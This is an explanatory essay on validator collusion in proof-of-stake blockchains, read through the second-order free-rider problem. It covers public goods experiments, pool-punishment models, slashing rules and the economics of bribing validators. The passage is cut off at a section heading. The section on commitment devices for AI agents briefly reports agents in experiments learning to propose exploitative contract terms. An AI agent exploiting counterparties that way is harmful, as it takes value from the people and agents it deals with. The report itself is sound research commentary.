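# Validator collusion and the problem of who punishes the punishers

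## The punishment puzzle and the validator's job

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Validators check new entries and vote on them, usually after locking up a deposit that they can lose if they cheat. Validator collusion is coordination among validators against the ledger's rules or its users. It belongs to an older group of problems, known as collective action problems, that economists, sociologists and biologists study. In these problems, a group does better if everyone contributes, but each member does better by letting others contribute. Punishing members who don't contribute can solve this only if somebody is willing to punish them.

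Punishing a cheat can take time and money or put the punisher at risk, while the whole group benefits whether or not everyone helped. Even members who contribute faithfully therefore have a reason to leave the punishing to others, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. On a blockchain, a program can confiscate a cheat's deposit without anyone having to be brave or public-spirited. If AI agents come to trade and make contracts with one another in large numbers, this kind of enforcement might spare them the need for punishers. But the program runs only if validators run it, and validators can take bribes or form cartels. Some writers hold that automatic penalties still solve the problem. Others think that it reappears among the validators, that programmable contracts help conspirators more than enforcers, or that a community's readiness to abandon a corrupted ledger solves it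 from outside.

### The public goods game

Economists study contributions with an experiment called the public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of 182 male students at a German university, used a common version. Four players receive 20 units of money each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps the 20 units while the others give theirs, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24, so the three contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. If nobody gives anything, everyone stays at 20.

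Each unit in the pot returns 0.4 units to the person who gave it, so the giver loses 0.6 no matter what the others do. Keeping all 20 units leaves a player with 12 more than giving them all. With n players and a multiplier r, each unit returns r/n to its giver. The dilemma arises whenever r is greater than 1, so the group gains from a contribution, but less than n, so the giver loses by it. The mathematician Karl Sigmund's review *Punish or perish?* (2007) uses an example with six players who have 10 dollars each and a pot that triples. The giver gets back half of every dollar, and selfish players again give nothing.

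Suppose the players can now see who gave what and can pay to fine one another. The experimenter collects both the fine and the fee the punisher pays to impose it. In the four-player example, using invented figures, each unit a punisher spends takes three units from the target. Two of the three contributors spend 4 units each on the free rider, who loses 24 and drops from 44 to 20. A player who expects this punishment will contribute, because contributing would bring 32.

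The fines work, but they leave the contributors with unequal amounts. The two who punished have 20 units left, and the one who did not punish has 24. That player contributed the full share to the pot and broke no rule, but is 4 units ahead because the others did the fining.

Punishers can earn back what they spend when a group stays together. If the free rider reforms, each contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32, so spending 4 on punishment earns the punisher an extra 8 in every later round. But a contributor who didn't punish gets the same 8 without spending anything. Where people are unlikely to meet again, the punisher loses even this return, because the reformed free rider's contributions go to strangers. Price et al. (2002) conclude that, in evolution as well as in economics, punishment is itself a public good and second-order free riders should do better than punishers.

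### What people do in the laboratory

Players who care only about income should never punish strangers, and should never contribute if they expect no punishment. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in an experiment published in 2002. Groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same co-player twice and a punisher could expect nothing in return.

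People punished anyway, and mostly they punished those who had held back. Sigmund summarises the 2002 experiment together with an earlier one by the same pair. Average contributions were slightly over half of the endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it, a difference due to the threat alone. The gap grew much wider with repetition, as contributions fell from round to round without fines and climbed quickly to almost 100% with them. Sigmund partly pools the two experiments, and one of them included groups that stayed together, so the figure of almost 100% is not a result for strangers only. Punishment raised contributions in both kinds of group.

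Punishment raised contributions, but fining is expensive, and the players' average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without. The game lasted only a few rounds, though, and Sigmund expects the balance to improve later on, once most players cooperate and fines are seldom needed.

The motive for punishing is also less clear than it looks. Fehr and Gächter pointed to anger at defectors. In a later variation that Sigmund describes, a lottery replaced the contribution stage, so the high earners had done nothing wrong. Many players still paid to reduce those earnings, spending about as much as others had spent on punishing free riders. Some apparent punishment of cheats may therefore come from dislike of inequality. But contributors also fined defectors, with more than double the effort, in a version where a fine cost the punisher as much as the target and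 so could not narrow the gap between them.

The experiments show that many people will pay to punish, whatever their mix of anger and envy. They do not show that punishing benefits the punisher, and it would be rash to expect the same behavior from a business or program set up to earn a return. Sigmund remarks that peer punishment seems relatively rare outside the laboratory. Villagers find it easier to gossip about a bully than to confront him, and large societies leave punishment to police and courts and forbid private retribution.

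### Who punishes the non-punishers?

The sociologist Pamela Oliver described the problem in 1980 as a second-order dilemma, a public goods problem within the solution to another one. Toshio Yamagishi studied it in the laboratory in a 1986 paper on sanctioning systems as public goods. Boyd and Richerson (1992) brought it into evolutionary theory in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, and added that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it is useful. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the objection that explaining cooperation by the threat of punishment only raises the question of why anyone punishes, since contributors who do not punish can exploit those who do. They add that if punishing brings a private benefit, the habit may spread at first but cannot get beyond a modest frequency.

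Sigmund traces the decay from a population in which nearly everyone contributes and punishes. A lone defector does badly there because nearly everyone fines them. A newcomer who contributes but never punishes does exactly as well as the residents while there is nobody to punish, so the type can spread by chance. When a defector occasionally appears, the newcomer does slightly better than the residents, who pay to impose the fine. The non-punishers multiply until too few punishers remain to keep defectors out. The defectors then displace everyone, including the non-punishers.

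Cooperation is harder to restore than to lose. A few punishers in a population of defectors have to fine almost everyone they meet, which ruins the punishers and barely affects the defectors. Both states are therefore stable against small disturbances, though cooperation is somewhat less stable than defection.

Punishing contributors who fail to punish defectors recreates the original problem, because this second-order punishment also lowers the punisher's payoff. A player who contributes and punishes defectors, but leaves the punishment of non-punishers to others, avoids that loss. Second-order punishment therefore needs third-order punishment to sustain it, and so on without end. Nor can each order police the one below it, because the better enforcement works, the fewer chances there are to see who fails to punish. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) likewise point out in *Social learning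 promotes institutions for governing the commons* that where everyone contributes, nobody can tell a punisher from someone who would not have punished.

Sigmund reported in 2007 that experiments had failed to find people punishing non-punishers. Mathew (2017) studied the Turkana of Kenya, who have no central authority to make men join risky raids against other groups and rely on informal sanctions by peers. She asked people to react to short invented cases. They disapproved of those who failed to punish free riders, and also of those who punished irresponsibly. Reacting to a story requires no sacrifice, so her study is better evidence that such norms exist than that people make sacrifices to uphold them. Still, the stakes in her setting are higher than any student experiment can match.

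Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found in a theoretical comparison that cooperation at the second level can be surprisingly robust relative to cooperation at the first. He gives some of the credit to hypocrites, who supply enforcement by pressing others to contribute even though they hold back themselves. The regress therefore shows that enforcement needs support from something other than the punisher's immediate gain, not that it must collapse. This need grows with scale, since the models that existed before *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) made altruistic cooperation among non-relatives stable only in small groups.

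The literature offers four standard solutions. Reputation helps because people who can see who contributed may withhold favours from a free rider without losing anything themselves. Conformity helps because people copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour, so punishment can persist once most members practise it, though conformity works against it before then. Optional participation helps because members can leave when defectors take over, and small groups of cooperators can then start again. Pooled punishment has members pay into a common fund before anyone cheats, which exposes those who do not pay and lets the fund punish them too. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) found that punishing non-payers was indispensable in his own model.

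A punishment pool is like a police force, while peer punishment is like a vigilante. Of the four ways out of the punishment puzzle, the pool is the most similar to a blockchain's penalties, because both commit resources to enforcement in advance. However, members of a pool pay to have others punished, whereas a validator posts a deposit that can be taken as its own punishment.

### What validators do, and what they can lose

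A blockchain groups transactions into blocks and arranges the blocks in one sequence. The validators' job is to ensure that everyone who reads the ledger sees the same sequence as it grows. They check each new block against the rules and sign votes for it. Once validators with enough combined weight have signed, the block is final, and the signatures form a certificate that any outsider can check. In a proof-of-stake system, a validator's weight usually depends on its stake, the deposit it has locked up. The system's guarantees hold as long as validators who break the rules, by malice or by accident, hold less than a fixed share of the total weight.

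The most important violation here is equivocation, which means signing two conflicting blocks. Suppose one block records a payment to a merchant and a rival block sends the same coins back to the buyer. If both become final, the merchant hands over the goods because of the payment in one block, while the buyer keeps the money in the other. An ordinary validator would need accomplices with enough weight to finalize both blocks.

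The usual case for penalties starts from the search for those accomplices. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) sets out this argument fairly before attacking it. Without a penalty, a validator can sign both blocks and wait to see who follows. If enough others do, the attack succeeds, and if not, the validator loses nothing. Slashing, the confiscation of stake, is meant to make this attempt costly. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks creates public proof of its own guilt before it learns whether anyone will join. Chung and Liu-Zhang put the stake behind Ethereum, a leading proof-of-stake blockchain, at roughly a hundred billion dollars, and note that Ethereum's own documentation measures the cost of an attack by the value of the stake.

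Their model divides slashing into three operations. Validators first produce evidence, which in most current systems is just the pair of signatures. A fixed procedure then accepts or rejects the evidence, with no room for judgement. A second fixed procedure calculates the validator's new balance, which may be slightly lower after a minor fault and zero after equivocation. The offender loses nothing until a transaction that applies the new balance enters a finalized block.

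This last requirement exists because a stake is an entry in the ledger, and the only way to change an entry is to add a block that changes it. If each computer applied penalties by itself as soon as it saw the evidence, computers that had received different messages would disagree about who owned what, which is what the blockchain is meant to prevent. Chung and Liu-Zhang point out that when an attack splits the ledger into two finalized histories, a validator may have lost its stake in one and kept it in the other.

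A slashing penalty needs the votes of validators, the same group it threatens. As Chung and Liu-Zhang put it, "The enforcer is the defendant." If enough validators collude, they can censor the evidence by keeping it out of every block they finalize. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this kind of penalty algorithmic slashing and contrast it with social slashing, where an authority outside the protocol takes the stake: a court, a governance vote, or a community that moves to a new version of the ledger without the offenders' deposits.

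### The two problems side by side

The public goods game and the blockchain have the same outline, though the parts do not all match.

| | Public goods game with fines | Proof-of-stake blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit | The multiplied pot | One history that everybody can rely on |
| Cheat | A player who keeps the endowment | A validator who signs conflicting blocks |
| Penalty | A fine, which the punisher pays to impose | Loss of the cheat's own stake |
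| Who must act for the penalty to bite | Any one player | Validators with enough weight to finalize the block that contains it |
| Second-order free rider | A contributor who leaves the fining to others | A validator who breaks no rule but leaves checking and resistance to others |

Under normal conditions, the comparison favours the blockchain. A validator pays almost nothing to include one more transaction in a block, and the money comes from the offender. The gap of 4 units between punishers and bystanders in the four-player example almost disappears. The argument that automatic penalties solve the puzzle relies on this case, and it is strong when there is a lone offender among honest validators.

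The row on who must act supports the opposite conclusion. An angry player in the laboratory can fine a cheat whatever the rest of the group does, but one honest validator cannot slash anybody, because it can only propose or support a block that others must also sign. The laboratory also has an experimenter outside the game who collects the fines, does not keep them and does not take bribes. The experiments therefore measure whether people will pay for enforcement that is certain to happen. A blockchain has no such outsider, so the validators administer the game they play.

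### Three ways for enforcement to fail

A validator can let enforcement down in several ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The least dramatic failure is not checking. Verifying blocks takes computing power and care, and a validator that trusts others to have verified a block can sign it without checking. A validator can also fail to resist an attack that it knows is under way. Resisting might mean refusing to build on blocks that leave out evidence, alerting others, or siding with an honest minority version of the ledger and losing income if that version fails. The remaining failure is selling non-enforcement, where the validator accepts payment to leave evidence out or to sign what it should not.

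Not checking and not resisting are free riding in the strict sense. The validator saves an expense, still benefits from a reliable ledger as long as others maintain it, and doesn't want it to fail. Selling is corruption, because an outsider or fellow validator who profits from the damage pays the validator, and the payment can be far larger than what free riding saves.

In the four-player game, a contributor who does not fine the free rider saves 4 units. Each contributor who does fine takes 12 units from the free rider, who would gladly pay to prevent it. If the free rider gives 1 unit to each of the two would-be punishers, they end with 25 instead of 20, and the free rider ends with 42 instead of 20. The two now do better than the bystander, who still has 24 because he shirked without being paid to. The bargain holds unless the bystander is willing to spend 4 units of his own to fine the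 free rider.

Corruption depends on free riding here, because a bribe buys only the validators who take it and succeeds because the others find it too expensive to intervene. The two problems need different remedies. A modest reward may be enough to get validators to check blocks, since it has to cover only the cost of checking. Preventing bribery requires that a validator expect to lose more by taking the bribe than the buyer is prepared to offer.

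### When a validator refuses a bribe

How large must that expected loss be? Take a validator who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Someone offers it a bribe b to join an attack, payable whether or not the attack succeeds. Four other quantities enter the decision:

- q, the chance that a penalty against this validator will actually execute if it accepts;
- s, the stake that it would then lose;
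- d, its pivotality, meaning the amount by which its joining raises the attack's chance of success;
- h, its own share of the damage if the attack succeeds.

Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds without this validator. If it refuses, it expects to lose p × h, its share of damage that others may cause anyway. If it accepts, it gains b, expects to lose q × s through slashing, and expects to lose (p + d) × h through the damage, which its own help has made more likely. The term p × h appears on both sides and cancels. The validator does better to refuse when

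b < q × s + d × h.

On the right-hand side, q × s is the protocol's deterrent, and d × h is the validator's private interest in the health of the ledger. When the deterrent fails, only that private interest restrains a selfish validator.

In an invented example, a successful attack would do 1 billion dollars of damage, spread evenly over 1,000 equal validators, so each validator's loss h is 1 million dollars. (This can exceed the stake because a validator may also lose future fees and whatever else it keeps on the ledger.) Each validator has a stake s of 500,000 dollars, and its participation raises the attack's chance of success by one percentage point, so d is 0.01. If the probability of slashing q is 90%, the deterrent is worth 450,000 dollars and the private interest 10,000, so a bribe must exceed 460,000 dollars to tempt a validator. If the attackers can keep every penalty out of the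 ledger, q is zero and any bribe above 10,000 dollars is enough. Although the stake is the same in both cases, an attacker who needs 667 of the validators would have to offer about 307 million dollars in total in the first and less than 7 million in the second.

The example also shows how much of the problem is free riding. One validator's refusal lowers the chance of a billion-dollar loss by one percentage point, which is worth 10 million dollars to the validators together but only 10,000 to the one who refuses. With q at zero, a selfish validator will therefore accept 20,000 dollars to impose an expected loss of 10 million on the group. A validator who weighed everyone's losses like its own would demand 500 times as much. By turning down money it would be better off taking, such a validator resembles the public-spirited punisher of the older literature, who punishes at a personal loss.

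The same reasoning applies to both kinds of free riding, with the cost of checking or resisting in place of the bribe, and d × h as the validator's share of the harm its effort would prevent on average. At least under a rule that punishes only double signing, q × s then mostly drops out, because a validator who fails to check has signed nothing contradictory and left no evidence.

The formula leaves out conscience, legal liability and the value of a good name, all of which raise the price of a validator. It also treats q as a given number, but each validator's q depends on what it expects the others to do, because a penalty executes only if enough of them put the evidence into a finalized block. Suppose the bribe is 100,000 dollars. A validator that believes its colleagues will refuse puts q near 0.9 and refuses too, because 100,000 is well short of 460,000. If it believes that most of them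 have accepted, it puts q near zero and accepts. It may also put its own d near zero, since the attack will go ahead without it. Either belief comes true if everyone holds it, much as populations of punishers and populations of defectors each kept the other out in Sigmund's account. The break-even point is where 500,000 × q + 10,000 equals 100,000, at q = 0.18, so each validator refuses the bribe if it thinks the others are more than 18% likely to carry out the penalty.

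## The case that automatic penalties remove the puzzle

A validator that expects to be penalized will refuse a bribe it would accept if it expected to escape punishment. Those who think automatic penalties solve the puzzle argue that a protocol can make the penalty nearly certain, even if validators care only about money.

Peer punishment is fragile because members must act after the offence, when each can hope that somebody else will take on the burden. A proof-of-stake protocol takes a deposit from each validator in advance, so no validator can leave the others to fund the penalties. Once an offence is proven, a fixed rule imposes the loss, regardless of whether the other validators are angry or are friends of the offender.

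Somebody still has to submit the proof, but the protocol can pay for that out of the confiscated stake. In the four-player game, two punishers spent 4 units each to take 24 from a free rider. If they shared a third of the fine, each would get the 4 units back, and any larger share would make punishing profitable. Such a bounty would invite false accusations in a village, but it is much safer on a blockchain because nobody can produce a validator's signature without its secret key. The protocol can therefore rely on one reporter who wants the reward instead of a group of altruists.

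Designers can also aim the penalty at conspiracies rather than accidents by raising it when more validators offend together. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook on Ethereum, describes a penalty in two stages. Under the rules that Ethereum adopted shortly before its switch to proof of stake in 2022, an offender first lost 1/32 of its stake, up to 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency). A second penalty followed 18 days later and grew with the total stake that other offenders lost in the 18 days before and after. eth2book explains that the designers wanted a multiplier of three because finalizing conflicting blocks takes at least a third of the validators. If validators with a tenth of all stake offend together, each therefore loses roughly 30% in the second stage, and if a third do, each loses everything. A lone offender loses nothing in the second stage, because the calculation rounds small amounts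 down to zero.

### Five ways to play

The main evolutionary support for this view is the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, which Sigmund and De Silva built with Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert. Random groups from a population get the chance to play a public goods game in which each contribution goes only to the other players. The players have no public spirit. From time to time they compare earnings and copy someone who does better, and very occasionally they try a strategy at random.

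In the simulations a group has five members, and a contribution costs 1 unit and triples in value. There are five strategies:

- Contributors pay 1 unit into the pot and nothing towards punishment.
- Defectors join the game and pay nothing.
- Non-participants stay out and earn a safe 1 unit.
- Pool-punishers pay 1 unit into the pot and, before the game starts, another 0.7 into a punishment fund. Each pool-punisher adds 0.7 to the fine that every defector in the group must pay.
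- Peer-punishers pay 1 unit into the pot, wait to see who defected, and then spend 0.7 on each defector to take 0.7 away.

The outcome depends on whether the fund also fines players who contribute to the pot but not to the fund. The table gives the earnings, calculated from these numbers, of one player whose four partners are all pool-punishers.

| Strategy | Fund fines defectors only | Fund also fines those who do not pay into it |
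|---|---|---|
| Pool-punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributor | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Peer-punisher | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Non-participant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the fund fines only defectors, a contributor who skips the fee (a second-order free rider) earns 2.0, while the pool-punishers earn 1.3. Others copy the free rider, the fund runs out of money and defectors move in. When the fund also fines those who skip the fee, no alternative earns as much as 1.3, so a population of pool-punishers is stable. The second-order free rider now earns less than the defector, because both pay the same fine of 2.8 but the defector has kept the contribution.

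A population of defectors can reach this state only if people first stop participating. Defectors who meet only each other earn nothing, so people begin to stay out and take the safe 1 unit. Once nearly everyone has left, two contributors who meet earn 2 each and two pool-punishers earn 1.3 each, so either type can spread. If contributors spread first, defectors exploit them and the cycle begins again, but the cycle stops if pool-punishers spread first and fine non-payers.

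In the limiting case where people always copy higher earners and hardly ever experiment, the long-run share of each strategy can be calculated exactly. If there are no peer-punishers and the fund fines only defectors, contributors, defectors and non-participants each make up two-sevenths of the population and pool-punishers make up one-seventh. If the fund also fines people who don't pay into it, pool-punishers make up the whole population. When all five strategies are available, peer-punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100 if non-payers aren't fined. If they are fined, pool-punishers again make up the whole population.

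The result depends on two conditions. Joining must be voluntary, because in a compulsory game defectors win and stay dominant. The fee for the fund must also be low enough that those who pay it do better than those who stay out. Even then, when everyone contributes and no one needs punishing, pool-punishers earn 1.3 units each, 35% less than the 2 units peer-punishers earn, because they still have to pay the fee.

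A blockchain meets the first condition because nobody has to become a validator. It also improves on the model in one respect, since an honest validator gets its deposit back on leaving and gives up only the use of the money in the meantime, while a member who pays into a punishment fund never gets the fee back. But the fund catches second-order free riders because everyone can see who has paid. A validator's deposit is just as visible, but its diligence in checking blocks is not, so the model supports the claim about funding penalties better than any claim about diligence.

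Large populations of AI agents raise a further worry. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that in earlier models pool punishment rarely emerged in very large populations, even with optional participation, because of second-order free riders. They propose a matching fund that rewards cooperation, including payments into the punishment pool. The fund helps the population move from free riding to pool punishment and eventually disappears. A blockchain's rewards to its validators might play a similar role, though they don't disappear.

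### Punishment funds among neighbours

Sigmund's groups form at random, but most people, and probably most software agents, deal repeatedly with the same few partners. Perc placed his players on a square grid where each interacts only with neighbors, and found that a punishment fund can take hold there without any option to stay out. His punishers pay a fee β into the fund. Defectors pay a fine γ, and contributors who skip the fee pay a fine δ × γ, where δ is at most 1.

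Punishers and fee-dodgers contribute the same amount to the pot, so they differ only in that punishers pay the fee and fee-dodgers pay the reduced fine. Punishers therefore prevail when the reduced fine, δ × γ, is greater than the fee, β. If the fee is 1 and fee-dodgers pay half the full fine, the tipping point is a full fine of 2. The change at that point was abrupt in Perc's simulations. Fee-dodgers eliminated the punishers at a full fine of 1.99, and punishers eliminated the fee-dodgers at 2.01.

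Perc also tracked whether the fund was solvent, meaning that the fees covered the cost of punishing everyone who deserved it. Under favourable conditions, it stayed solvent even when defectors occupied up to half of the grid. The main threat to the fund in this model came from members who cooperated but didn't pay the fee, since solvency was impossible if even a tiny fraction of them survived.

### An experiment with real money

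*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the 2010 model's predictions on 100 people in 20 groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out for a sure 0.40 euros or join a public goods game and contribute either 0.50 euros or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among those who had joined. Peer punishment cost the target 1 euro and the punisher 0.50 euros. For pool punishment, described in the instructions as the police, a player paid a tax of 0.50 euros before seeing what anyone had contributed, and each taxpayer then added 1 euro to every offender's fine.

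Six groups had only peer punishment in the decisive game, six had only the police, and eight had both. After two practice games, they played ten rounds in which contributors who did not punish were not fined, and then 15 in which those contributors paid the same fine as defectors. In a group with four taxpayers, a player who saved 0.50 euros in tax could now lose 4 euros.

In the eight groups that had both systems, the police displaced peer punishment. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of players paid the tax in 87.5% of rounds on average, and three or more players never used peer punishment in the same round. The players earned less as a result. With only the police available, fines on non-payers raised contributions but cut average earnings by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues calculate that the groups would have earned more by abandoning the police and returning to peer punishment,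 but any player who stopped paying first would have lost money.

The results did not fully match the model's predictions. Where peer punishment was the only kind available, peer-punishers were predicted to become the majority, but a majority of players used it in only 27% of the last ten rounds because there was rarely anyone to punish. Before the fines on non-payers began, players with both options used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicted they would use the police less. In the six groups that had only the police, a majority paid the tax in 83% of the late rounds, but with so few groups, that figure is too uncertain to establish a clear majority.

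The experimenters, not the players, introduced the fines on non-payers. This matters because Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2013) report in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* that people usually refuse to punish those who cooperate but do not punish. When their subjects could choose an authority by moving between communities, they were biased against one that fined such people, and this bias cost them money. A protocol designer can include the unpopular rule from the start, as the experimenters did, which is an advantage of software provided that people still choose to join.

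### What a bribe has to cost

In the blockchain version of the argument, the deposit sets a minimum cost for corrupting validators. Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb develop this argument in *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (2023), published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. They compare the least an attack can cost with the most it can earn, and call the attack unprofitable if the cost is greater. Both work at EigenLabs, whose product EigenLayer relies on slashing, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

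The argument begins with a protocol that has no slashing and relies on the fear that an attack would destroy the value of its token. Each validator has a stake S and expects a reward R for honest work. A briber offers a validator B1 for cooperating if the attack fails and B2 if it succeeds. The table shows the validator's payoff without and with slashing.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
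| No slashing, refuses | S + R | 0 |
| No slashing, accepts | S + B1 | B2 |
| Slashing, refuses | S + R | S |
| Slashing, accepts | B1 | B2 |

Without slashing, accepting is better in both columns as long as B1 is greater than R and B2 is greater than zero. Suppose R is $20,000, and the briber promises each validator $21,000 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds. Every selfish validator accepts, the attack succeeds, and the briber owes each of them $1. The attack makes their stakes worthless, but no validator could have saved its own stake by refusing.

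With slashing, a validator that accepts a bribe loses its stake S whatever happens, so the bribe has to replace the whole stake. Each of two conflicting blocks needs signatures from two-thirds of the validators, so at least a third must sign both. With N equal validators, the attack therefore costs at least (N/3) × S, or one-third of all the stake. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) estimates the stake behind Ethereum at 33 billion dollars in June 2023, which gives a minimum cost of 11 billion. It estimates the assets on the blockchain at about 410 billion, so the bound alone does not show that an attack would be unprofitable, although no attacker could expect to steal everything.

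The bound depends on the two entries for a successful attack in the table with slashing. A successful attack leaves two finalized histories, and Kannan and Deb assume that someone submits the evidence to the canonical fork, the version that everyone then treats as the real ledger. On that fork, attackers lose their stakes and honest validators keep theirs. This amounts to setting q, the chance that the penalty executes, to 1 in the previous section's refusal condition. The entry S for honest validators also assumes that the token keeps its value, whereas the table without slashing assumed a complete collapse.

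The first assumption is easier to defend for EigenLayer, which lets validators pledge the stake they already hold on Ethereum as security for other services. If they cheat one of those services, their stake is confiscated on Ethereum, where the cheats may be a small minority. Kannan and Deb argue that even if one company held all the stake behind a service, Ethereum could still take it. The cheats no longer have to enforce their own penalty, but enforcement now depends on Ethereum's validators.

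*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* proves that no protocol can make attacks expensive in the absence of a general collapse if the attacker has a third of the resources and the network is sometimes unreliable. The same is true if the attacker has half of the resources and honest participants may drop out from time to time. The bound of (N/3) × S applies to an attacker who has bribed a third of the stake, so it requires a reliable network as well as a canonical fork.

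### When honesty is stable

A validator's best choice depends on what the other validators do, so a high price for bribes does not by itself show that validators will refuse them. In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) looked for equilibria, where no validator gains by changing its behaviour alone. They assume that all validators are selfish and that the briber wants them to sign conflicting blocks. The briber pays in dollars, so the bribe holds its value even if the attack crashes the token's price.

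If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, universal honesty is an equilibrium even without slashing, because a validator that cheats alone fails and is not paid. A briber who pays for the double signature whether or not the attack succeeds is harder to counter. Without slashing, universal honesty is then not an equilibrium, because any validator too small to cause damage alone can take the money at no risk.

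Karakostas and colleagues show when slashing changes this. As long as no validator holds a third of the voting power, it is an equilibrium for every validator to be honest if and only if no bribe exceeds its recipient's deposit, valued at the token's normal price. A briber might get around this by offering a few validators very large sums. But if the total budget is no more than a third of all deposits, there is still an equilibrium in which some validators take bribes but too few do so for the attack to succeed. At January 2024 prices, that limit was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and, for two smaller blockchains, $793 million for Cosmos and $216 million for Tezos.

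The same model also has a bad equilibrium, in which every validator takes the bribe. It exists if each bribe is worth at least as much as the deposit would be after a successful attack lowers the token's price. Suppose a validator has deposited 100 tokens worth 10 dollars each, and an attack would cut the price to 2 dollars. If the others are honest, the validator risks 1,000 dollars by cheating, so it refuses a bribe of 500 dollars. If the others have all accepted, it cannot stop the attack and its deposit will soon be worth 200 dollars, so it takes the bribe. Both outcomes are stable for any bribe between 200 and 1,000 dollars.

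So the more damage an attack does, the less it costs to keep everyone in it. If a successful attack would make the token worthless, the deposit deters nobody who expects the attack to succeed, even when the confiscation works perfectly. Karakostas and colleagues therefore support a narrower claim than Kannan and Deb do, that slashing can keep honest validators honest but does not guarantee that they start out honest. Slashing also works only for offences that leave proof, which is why both teams exclude censorship.

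### Commitment devices for AI agents

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) is an early argument for giving such tools to AI agents. Research on cooperation between AI systems often assumes that an agent can bind itself, for example by letting others inspect the program it will run, or that a trusted mediator will coordinate everyone. Sun and colleagues ask where that trust would come from when agents deal with strangers over real money. They consider law and regulation too slow, and they cite litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning against relying on a single powerful mediator. They propose making commitments enforceable through cryptography and smart contracts, which already govern dealings between trading programs with millions or billions of dollars at stake. Most of the researchers work at the Ethereum Foundation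 or at Flashbots, a company that studies how value is extracted from blockchain transactions, and they know the weaknesses of this approach well.

The people who run a commitment device can exploit it. A validator that assembles a block sees the waiting transactions first and can insert its own just before or after them at the other traders' expense. Similarly, an intermediary that vouches for the program an AI agent is running could take a bribe to misreport it, and no single agent could prove it. Agents can also feed false information into a contract, which then executes as written. In experiments where agents learned to write contracts for one another, some learned to propose terms that left the other side almost nothing.

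Sun and colleagues see two ways to guarantee that an agent keeps its word. The agent can supply a mathematical proof that it ran the promised program, but in 2023 this made even a small language model such as GPT-2 10 to 20 times slower. The more common method, which takes less computation, is to watch for violations and penalise them, much as slashing does. They concede that this is inadequate when a rare violation can bring an enormous gain, and they cite a loss of 20 million dollars from one such imbalance. They also acknowledge a large gap in research on applying these methods to AI agents and call for experiments. Their paper gives a reason to try decentralized enforcement among AI agents, but it has no results showing that the agents would cooperate better.

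### A penalty that always lands

This case assumes that the penalty will be carried out. In the 2010 model, the fine follows from a formula once members have paid into the fund, and a preprint of *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* explicitly sets aside the question of "who guards the guardians". In Perc's model, offenders pay their fines even when the fund is in deficit. In the laboratory, the experimenters enforced the penalties. Karakostas and colleagues define a deposit as lost if the validator signs twice, and Kannan and Deb rely on a canonical fork on which to take the deposit.

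That premise is reasonable when one validator cheats and the rest are honest, but much less so when there are enough cheats to keep the evidence out of the ledger.

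## The case that the puzzle moves up to the validators

In a September 2026 paper, Chung and Liu-Zhang argue against algorithmic slashing because a large enough coalition can block its own punishment. Collateral works in ordinary lending because the bank can seize it without the borrower's consent, whereas on a blockchain it is as if the borrowers had to vote for the seizure.

Penalties that grow with the number of offenders can be hardest to enforce when they are largest. On Polkadot, another proof-of-stake blockchain, a validator that equivocates loses a share of its stake equal to (3x/n)², up to 100%, where x is the number of offenders and n the number of validators. Under this formula, from Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, one offender among 100 validators loses 0.09%, ten offenders lose 9% each, and 34 lose everything. Sixty-seven offenders should also lose everything, but if finality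 takes two-thirds of the votes, they can finalize blocks without the other 33 validators and will lose their stakes only if they vote for the penalty.

The validators' double role is even clearer in some designs. In the slashing system described for Aztec, a network built on top of Ethereum, validators chosen to propose blocks vote on individual validators' offences.

### The monopoly threshold

Chung and Liu-Zhang define a monopoly threshold to describe how large a coalition must be before it can block its own punishment. It is the smallest voting weight at which any coalition of that weight or more can, with a single plan, finalize any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. The plan must work with certainty and without forging anyone's signature. A coalition of all the validators could do this in any natural protocol, so a threshold exists, but Chung and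 Liu-Zhang give no general figure because it depends on the protocol and the network.

A coalition with two-thirds of the votes should be enough where a block needs two-thirds, since it can finalize blocks alone. An attacker needs only about half that share to produce two finalized histories. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, puts the stake at risk in such an attack at 34%. An attacker of that size depends on honest validators splitting their votes between the two histories, and those on either side can still try to record the evidence.

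Ethereum's own *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the limit of automatic punishment at a similar point. It says the protocol would destroy the attackers' stake if they held 33% or 51% of the total, but "social consensus" would have to do so if they held 66%. The claim about 51% looks optimistic, because the same page says that an attacker with 51% can censor transactions and might censor evidence too. But Ethereum's documentation and its critics both say the protocol can't punish the largest coalitions.

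### Finding accomplices for free

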